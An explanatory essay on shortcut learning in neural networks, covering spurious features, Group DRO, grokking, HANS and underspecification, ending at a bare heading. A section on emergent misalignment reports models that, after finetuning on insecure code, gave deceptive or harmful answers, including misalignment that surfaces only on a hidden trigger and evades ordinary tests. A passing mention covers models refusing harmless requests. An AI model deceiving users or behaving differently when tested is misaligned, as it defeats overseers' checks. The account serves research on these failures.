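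In images, a feature's availability can come from its area. A ResNet-18 trained on images of a colored circle and a colored square relied too much on the larger shape, even when its color predicted the label less well. This is consistent with networks relying too much on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. On Waterbirds-style images, shrinking the background or removing its color made networks better at recognizing birds in unusual settings. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in images where texture is the relevant information. Networks often relied on a few low-frequency components (the broad, gradual variations across an image), although the fine detail predicted the label better.

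Area can't be the whole explanation, however. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) altered a single pixel in every training picture of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Within each category they used the same position and color, chosen to differ strongly and consistently from the original pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures classified only 15.6% of unaltered ones correctly, compared with 94.0% after training on the originals. The network trained on the originals also got 99.5% of the altered training pictures right, so a rule that worked for both existed, but training on the altered pictures didn't find it.

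### Why a sufficient core feature isn't enough

If the core feature always gives the right answer and the spurious one sometimes fails, it isn't obvious why training should use the spurious one at all. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two mechanisms behind this, using deliberately easy tasks in which the core feature is also as simple as the spurious one.

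The first depends on the size of the weights. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the two-feature model, the core feature alone would need a weight of 1 and the spurious feature alone a weight of 0.25, but gradient descent approaches a mixture whose weights have a combined length of 0.243. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that classifying more images by their core features requires larger weights, possibly because bigger datasets contain more difficult examples. The weights can therefore be smaller if the model uses the background to classify the majority of images, where it agrees with the label, and makes the core weights just large enough for the minority.

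They call this a geometric skew and give bounds for its effect. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. For r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the feature lowers the margin by at least 1.2 and turns a margin of 1 into an error. For r = 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25, so the reversal lowers the margin by at most 0.5 and a margin of 1 stays positive.

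The second mechanism, a statistical skew, operates even when the solution with the smallest weights doesn't use the spurious feature. Suppose both features take the values +1 and −1, and the core feature always agrees with the label while the spurious one agrees 90% of the time. At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the first step raises the core weight by 1 unit and the spurious weight by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps favor the core feature but are much smaller. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues use, which is closely related to cross-entropy, the spurious weight levels off at about 1.10 while the core weight keeps growing very slowly. The spurious weight is 26% of the core weight after 100 units of training time and still 13% after 10,000.

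To isolate the second mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced dataset and duplicated the examples with the usual correlation until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying examples doesn't change the smallest weights that fit them, yet networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature. For linear models on these easy tasks, they also proved the converse, that models don't rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. They don't claim the same for deep networks on harder tasks, where other mechanisms may operate.

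### Whether more data or noisier training would help

More data can move a network off a shortcut, but only if the shortcut makes mistakes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule has the smallest total length, counting both its description and the corrections it needs. Suppose a core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut and is always right, while the shortcut is right 95% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the core rule has the smaller total after roughly 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is always right, its total stays smaller however much data is added. On a partly synthetic benchmark, as the data grew, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

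A less settled proposal is that noise in training affects whether a network learns shortcuts. The noise arises because each step usually uses only a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that small batches favor core features in the long run, whereas computing each step from the full dataset favors shortcuts. By contrast, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a model in which stochastic gradient descent eventually suppresses the core feature. In that model, the core feature is whether two inputs differ, and the shortcut is a simple linear feature that correlates with the label. The two papers analyze different models, so both theorems may be correct. The networks of Shah and colleagues were also trained with stochastic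 gradient descent and still ignored the complex features, so noise is not a dependable remedy, at least over ordinary training times.

### Core features that networks represent but underuse

The texture-preferring networks in the image experiments still encoded shape but gave it little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern with backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. When they tested it on pictures that mixed birds and backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% that a network trained only on gray backgrounds achieved. The network could recognize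 the birds, but a conflicting background had more influence on its predictions.

The weighting takes place largely in the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a score for each category. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze everything else and fitted a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. The table gives accuracy before and after:

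| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic or neutral comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

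This matters for the claim about penalized errors because a network that answers wrongly may already compute the features it needs for the right answer. If it only needs to weight them differently, a few examples can correct many answers. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, penalizing mistakes on 56 waterbirds on land mostly led the network to memorize them. Retraining the last layer on held-out examples penalizes the same kind of mistake, but the correction carries over to new pictures. One likely reason is that the network hasn't memorized the held-out examples, so they still reveal its reliance on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on the original training examples worked significantly less well.

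Despite their unused capacity, the networks kept making errors by relying on the background until the experimenters supplied examples on which relying on it raised the loss.

The Waterbirds network also had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining, on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it entirely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A simple classifier fitted to their internal features could still identify the bottom image accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than the digit. When the digit matched only 99% of the labels, the classifier could identify the vehicles too. Shah and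 colleagues had paired digits and vehicles in the same way, with a perfect correlation, and found networks completely insensitive to the vehicles. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also qualifies that result. By treating the strongest components of a network as its most important features, it obtains networks that do respond to the vehicle half.

Features also vary in how decodable they are. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that simpler features and those learned earlier take up more of a network's internal activity, so a core feature may be present but weakly represented. Reweighting then recovers only part of what full training could achieve. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on stylized pictures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such pictures had given 81%.

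*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that last-layer retraining works only if ordinary training has learned both features. The 2026 analysis of a suppressed core feature suggests that this isn't guaranteed. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group but left the models susceptible to spurious correlations.

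## When training corrects one error, what happens to the others?

In the last-layer experiments, a few held-out pictures were enough to correct a network's answers on many new ones, because the same weights produce all those answers. One can calculate how far a correction spreads in a single step of gradient descent.

### The effect of one step on other inputs

Let f(x) be a network's output for an input x, and let ℓ be the loss on that example. A gradient descent step on x changes the parameters by

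Δθ = −η · (dℓ/df(x)) · ∇f(x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x would rise for a small increase in each parameter. Now take another input x' that isn't in the training data. Its output changes by roughly ∇f(x') · Δθ: each parameter's movement, multiplied by the sensitivity of f(x') to that parameter and added up. Substituting the first formula gives

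Δf(x') ≈ −η · K(x', x) · dℓ/df(x), where K(x', x) = ∇f(x') · ∇f(x)

A correction at x therefore spreads to x' to the extent that the outputs at the two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. If they depend on different parameters, K is zero and the output at x' stays the same. If they depend on the same parameters in opposite ways, K is negative and the output at x' moves in the opposite direction.

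In a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the input itself, so K is the inner product of the two inputs and the formula is exact. Suppose that both weights start at zero, that the right output is 1 for each of four inputs of length 1, and that only (1, 0) is in the training data. One step raises the output there from 0 to 1:

| Input | K with (1, 0) | Output after the step | Error before | Error after |
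|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

Training penalized only the first error, but the second shrank by 80% and the fourth grew by 60%. So the strict claim, that training changes only the errors it penalizes, is false in general. It would hold only if K were zero between every training example and every other input, which is very unlikely in a network whose parameters all contribute to many answers.

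The original argument is still partly right. The formula doesn't include the right answer for x', so although unpenalized errors do change, only what x' has in common with the training examples can steer the change towards that answer. If the right output at (−0.6, 0.8) had been −0.6, the same step would have repaired that error instead of enlarging it. The changes also stop when the training errors are gone. Once the output at (1, 0) is right, the derivative of the loss is zero, so the remaining error of 0.2 at (0.8, 0.6) stays. Every step adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the weights, so w₂ never changes, and no amount of this training would fix the error at (0, 1).

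This is close to the moderate version, with K as a measurable but imperfect stand-in for shared features. In a deep network the gradients depend on the current parameters, so K changes during training. The formula also leaves out terms of order η², which can add up over many steps.

### From digits to language models

For a classifier, Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the corresponding formula for the logarithms of the predicted probabilities:

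Δ log p(x') ≈ −η · A(x') · K(x', x) · G(x)

G is the gap between the predicted probabilities at x and the right answer. K is now a matrix, because the network has one output per class, and A adjusts the result so that the probabilities at x' still add up to 1. Ren illustrated the formula with handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to mislabel a similar-looking 9 as a "4", but hardly changed its predictions for a picture of a 0. The step was unusually large, to make the effect visible.

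When training includes many examples, their effects on x' add up and can conflict. Ren followed individual examples in a small artificial dataset with three classes, including some whose labels were misleading. At first, similar, correctly labeled examples pushed the prediction for such an example towards the class that its features indicated. As the network learned those similar examples, their gaps shrank and so did their influence. The influence of the misleading label then outweighed theirs, and the network ended up fitting that label.

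Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply this decomposition to finetuning, which trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset. They use it to suggest why finetuning strengthens certain false answers, hypothesizing that a model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses the same decomposition to quantify how training on one prompt affects the response to another, but only for the first token (word or word fragment) of the response.

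A correction can even damage another answer to the same question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland explain why running it for too long, on responses that the model didn't generate itself, can make even the preferred responses less likely. They call this the "squeezing effect". Suppose that a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that a training step pushes down the third. The gradient raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first gains more. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, the probabilities become about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. If the second answer was the preferred one, pushing down the third has made it less likely. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, but the answer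 becomes more likely overall only if that push is stronger than the squeezing effect.

### Repairing a shortcut that has a name

If developers know which shortcut a network uses, they can make its errors more expensive. Sagawa and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method behind the improved Waterbirds result with a strong penalty on large weights. It requires a label for each training example's group, such as "waterbird on land". Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while Group DRO minimizes the average loss in whichever group is currently doing worst:

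minimize over θ: max over groups g of [average loss in group g]

Sagawa and colleagues tested it on the bird and hair-color tasks and on the task of judging the logical relation between two sentences, where negation words are the spurious feature. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
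|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Relation between sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After full training, Group DRO helped on the bird task but made almost no difference on the other two. In the update formula, Group DRO multiplies the gap between the network's predictions and the labels for the worst group's examples, and a network that has memorized those examples has almost no gap left. Stopping training early preserves the gap. Average accuracy was then 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than with ordinary training stopped equally early.

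The results in the early-stopped column for ordinary training also resemble Ren's results for misleading labels. At that stage, the network classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, probably because the many pictures with matching backgrounds had pushed its answers on the rare ones in the wrong direction. With full training, the network learned the rare ones too, but mostly by memorizing them.

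Group DRO repairs more than the individual errors it penalizes, since accuracy also improves on new pictures from the worst group. But the errors it repairs there are of the same kind as the ones it penalizes, and the experimenters had to identify that kind in advance.

### When there is more than one shortcut

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when they identify only one of two shortcuts. Their dataset, UrbanCars, contains composite pictures of cars, and the task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. Each car has a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

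Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy dropped when one or both cues didn't match. When Group DRO had labels only for the background, the drop for mismatched backgrounds shrank from about 15 percentage points to 4, but the drop for mismatched objects grew from 11 to 27. With labels only for the object, the reverse happened. Subtracting the drops from each network's accuracy on the usual mixture of pictures gives the accuracies themselves:

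| Group labels used in training | Usual mixture | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Training with labels for both shortcuts reduced both drops in accuracy, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the usual mixture. When only one cue was mismatched, accuracy was within two points of what ordinary training achieved. Accuracy improved substantially only on pictures with neither cue, from 28.4% to 75.2%.

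Methods that don't need group labels had the same problem. "Just Train Twice" trains a first network briefly, then trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first network relied mainly on the background, so the second round of training reduced the background drop to 8.1 points and increased the object drop to 13.3. With two passes, the first network relied less on the background and more on the object, and the final drops were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

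Accuracy can fall even if the network's reliance on the remaining shortcut stays the same, although Li and colleagues interpret such results as greater reliance. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and the car contributes 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5, each with a minus sign if it points to the wrong class. With a mismatched object, the total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the answer is right. If training removes the background's contribution, the total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The object has the same weight as before, but the background no longer offsets it. When both cues are mismatched, the total improves from −2.5 to −0.5.

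Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of this for a linear model. Making another shortcut uninformative never lowers accuracy in the worst group, but it can lower accuracy in other groups by removing what the paper calls "accidental support". The UrbanCars table fits this pattern, since each network with labels for one shortcut did worse on one kind of picture but better on pictures with neither cue. Alavi also tested the prediction on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background in the training pictures lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs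 and design the experiments, so independent checks would be valuable.

In another of Alavi's experiments, on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, randomizing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four misled. Repairing half of the shortcuts evidently didn't make the network avoid shortcuts in general. Group labels don't always solve the problem either. With four shortcuts that each match the label 95% of the time, all four mislead in about one picture in 160,000, and the training set had 8,000. Group DRO reached 34.4% accuracy in the worst group, while randomizing all four shortcuts gave about 71%.

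The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding a similar watermark to other pictures lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures made the network depend less on texture, but increased the watermark's effect on its accuracy for cartons from 30 points to 36. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so that increase amounts to three pictures. Retraining with random watermarks cut the overall loss of accuracy from about 25 points to 6 and left the texture and background scores almost unchanged, so fixing one shortcut doesn't always make another worse.

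### Grokking and weight decay

The update formula suggests that held-out errors should stop changing once the training errors are gone, but Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Grokking*. They trained networks on small sets of algorithmic problems. A typical problem of this type is addition modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of a sum. A network can memorize the training sums or learn a rule that also gives the held-out ones. In some cases, accuracy on held-out problems rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted its training set.

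Weight decay plays a large part in the usual explanation. It multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below 1 at each step, in addition to the ordinary gradient step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ) · θ − η · ∇L(θ)

λ sets the strength of the decay. Because the weights keep shrinking after the network gets every training answer right, the network keeps moving towards solutions that fit the training data with smaller weights. If the general rule needs smaller weights than memorization, the network eventually uses the rule. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier work that describes this as a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, the parts of the network that carry out each solution.

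*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives another reason why training can stall without weight decay. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss just by scaling up its weights. For instance, increasing a margin from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from about 0.0067 to 0.00005 without changing any answer. Weight decay prevents this by shrinking the weights.

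Experiments support a causal role for weight decay, but not the idea that it is always necessary. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), small transformers without weight decay didn't grok, and the researchers found no sign that the generalizing circuit had formed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports repeated runs of a network with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10:

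| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

A fifth of the runs grokked without any weight decay, and too much decay prevented learning. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) also produced grokking without decay, by starting the network with much larger weights. The improvement can be temporary. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* summarizes some work that describes a late collapse in which the network stops generalizing.

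Grokking again contradicts the strict version, because no training example penalized the held-out errors. The moderate version can account for it if a single generalizing circuit comes to produce the answers to both the training sums and the held-out ones. Weight decay itself is harder for the moderate version to explain. In the two-weight model above, suppose the right output at (0, 1) is 0 but w₂ starts at 0.5. Without weight decay, training only on (1, 0) never corrects this error. With decay of 0.1% per step, w₂ falls to about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.003 after 5,000. The error shrinks toward zero in every run, although training never penalized it and it shares nothing with a penalized error.

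The moderate version therefore needs an exception for pressures that act directly on the parameters, such as weight decay. Such a pressure doesn't reliably fix errors, because it shrinks the weights whether or not smaller weights give the right answer. If the right output at (0, 1) were 0.5, the same decay would turn a correct answer into an error.

### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning can also introduce errors on tasks unlike any in its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that finetuning a language model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws led it to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

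*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Finetuning the model on insecure code increased misalignment on all six of the paper's benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But of 12 open models, each finetuned with two random seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more.

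The content of the data may matter less than the original result suggested. *Position* reports that finetuning on harmless but unusual preferences also produced some misaligned answers. The experimenters collected 150 responses from each model to each of eight questions from Betley and colleagues' work, and had another model score them from 0 to 100 for coherence (whether the response made sense as an answer) and alignment. They counted a response as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After training on odd aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.88%) were misaligned. After training on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 were (4.52%). Another study had reported 4.01% after finetuning on deliberately misaligned code, though comparisons across studies are rough. Counting all 1,200 responses from each model, instead of only the coherent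 ones, would lower the first two rates to 4.5% and 3.9%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that researchers can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behavior.

To look for a shared mechanism, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow finetuning in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), using both the training prompts and unrelated evaluation questions. The changes on the two sets overlapped moderately to strongly. The moderate version needs this kind of evidence, which concerns the features themselves and doesn't infer them from the spread of the behavior. However, the overlap is a correlation and doesn't show that the shared changes caused the misaligned answers. The misalignment also varied across questions, and the model's internal activity on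 a question before finetuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

It is less clear how well a correction spreads. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this rapid recovery to differences in the length of the training responses. When they evened out the lengths and kept the content, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can also leave emergent misalignment that appears only when the context contains a trigger, so a model might pass a test on ordinary questions and still misbehave elsewhere.

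## Do language models also rely on brittle heuristics, and do they fail the same way each time?

Language models take shortcuts too. One well-documented case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For instance, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right without using grammar, by answering "implied" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. But the same rule gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

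### Word overlap and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models follow three rules of this kind:

| Rule | Answer "implied" if the hypothesis | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
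| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

The models learned from MNLI, a dataset of 392,702 labeled sentence pairs. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong one for 261. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. Even those 261 pairs are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise (such as "I don't care" paired with "I care"), and a model can handle these with a second shortcut that treats such negations as contradictions.

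To test whether a model uses the three shortcuts or the intended rule, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. A model that relies on them should therefore score near 100% on the first half and near 0% on the second, while a model that guesses should score about 50% on both. The nouns are interchangeable people, such as doctors and lawyers, so a model can't use plausibility to find the answer.

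All four models scored between 93% and 100% where the rules work. The table gives their accuracy on MNLI and on the pairs where each rule misleads:

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
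| BERT (a transformer pretrained on a large body of text) | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Crowd workers found HANS fairly hard, with 76% accuracy. But they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so these rules probably don't explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects in other tasks. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mainly to the training data, which did little to train BERT to use that information for this task. The image networks that relied on texture similarly underused shape.

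### Adding counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS. It might only have memorized the templates, so they repeated the training with some templates withheld and tested BERT on those. The results were uneven:

| Withheld template | Right answer | After MNLI alone | After adding other templates |
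|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not implied | 0% | 100% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors", so "The artists saw the authors" | Not implied | 8% | 84% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | Not implied | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists", so "The tourists supported the authors" | Implied | 100% | 0% |
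| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", so "The banker ran" | Implied | 100% | 3% |

The first two rows are further evidence against the strict version of the claim. The moderate version can explain them if the errors came from the same reliance on word overlap that the added pairs penalized.

In the last two rows, training turned right answers into wrong ones. The added data still included passive premises that didn't imply their hypotheses, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned a new shortcut from them, answering "not implied" to every passive premise.

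### A hundred runs of the same training

These results come from individual training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) finetuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much the runs would differ. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

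| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| of these, passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence misleads | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent misleads | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The runs' MNLI scores differ by at most 1.2 points, but their scores on misleading lexical overlap differ by as much as 50. BERT's 16% and its 0% on subject-object swaps in the first study therefore came from a single run, and another run could have scored very differently. A run that scored 55% had learned to use word order some of the time and wasn't just guessing, because every run also got at least 93% of the corresponding "implied" pairs right.

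The MNLI evaluation set could hardly have revealed the differences between these runs. If pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic are as rare among its 9,815 examples as in the training set, there are only six or seven of them. The runs also agreed closely on individual MNLI examples, with all 100 getting the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

Later work on these BERTs suggests that they learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that uses syntax and another that treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. It cites a 2022 finding that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter values where the loss is low. The split is a matter of degree, though, since even the best run failed on 45% of the misleading overlap pairs.

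### Underspecification

As with the stars and moons, rules that differ only outside the training distribution get the same training score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many such equally good models. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then affect which one it returns.

The paper separates underspecification from structural failures, in which a spurious feature improves predictions on the training distribution. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carry information that may not be visible in the lesion, so a model has to use them to get the best possible score, and every training run should learn to do so. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule would score as well as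 the shortcut, so some runs may learn the intended rule and others may not.

Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Fifty ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The researchers also replicated the instability on HANS and found that the seed used in BERT's pretraining matters. In another test, some BERTs relied heavily on links between gender and occupation, while others with similar scores on the ordinary task relied on them much less.

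Differences between training runs complicate the inference that errors persist when training doesn't penalize them. Training put almost no penalty on subject-object errors, and the model from one run made them every time, while the model from another avoided them in 66% of cases. The lack of a strong penalty made the outcome unreliable, but it didn't guarantee that the error would survive. This result fits the moderate version of the claim, which is about what training reliably removes.

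### Three kinds of failure

A low score on a test like HANS doesn't show whether a model fails consistently. Three kinds of failure need different comparisons:

| Failure | Comparison that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady wrong rule | Many questions of one type, across several runs | BERT's errors on passives in HANS |
| Variation between runs | The same questions, given to separately trained copies | BERT's errors on subject-object swaps |
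| Invariance failure | Equivalent questions, given to one model | A math answer that changes when someone adds an irrelevant detail |

In the original HANS study, models consistently applied wrong rules within a run. The hundred-run study found consistent rules on some sentence types and variation between runs on others. The underspecification experiments mainly show variation between runs. None of the three was designed to measure invariance failures.

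These kinds of failure can overlap. A rule that consistently uses an irrelevant detail, such as the grass under a cow, also produces invariance failures. But the distinction matters for preferences, because a system that consistently follows one wrong rule need not contradict itself, and two training runs can each be coherent but disagree with each other. An invariance failure is a conflict within one system, and it can affect choices and forecasts as well as math. Answers can also vary between repeated attempts at an identical question, and error-incoherence measures this variation.

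### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Arithmetic has exact procedures that work for numbers of any size, but language models don't necessarily learn them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the components responsible for the answer, they replaced each one's activity in turn with its activity on a different prompt and measured how the answer changed. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) could reproduce most of the model's performance.

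Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple numerical patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others are active when a number in the problem is even or lies in a certain range. No single pattern determines the answer, but the neurons' effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those below 165. Then 158, the right answer, is the only result whose score all three raise.

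Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. When the model got a problem wrong, it generally still had relevant neurons, but they gave slightly less total support to the right answer than on problems it got right.

The neurons follow fixed patterns, but those patterns support some answers better than others, which can explain why a model solves one subtraction and fails on a similar one. The study analyzed only one trained copy of each model, so it doesn't show whether a copy from another training run would fail on the same problems.

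The small networks in the grokking experiments eventually learned a general rule for modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues found no switch to a general rule when they followed Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, through training. Heuristics already accounted for most of its accuracy at the earliest stage they examined, after 23,000 of 143,000 steps, and the model gradually developed more of the heuristics it had at the end of training. The models had to answer without writing out any steps, and they read a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that reads separate digits or writes out its steps might work differently.

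### Math problems with changed details

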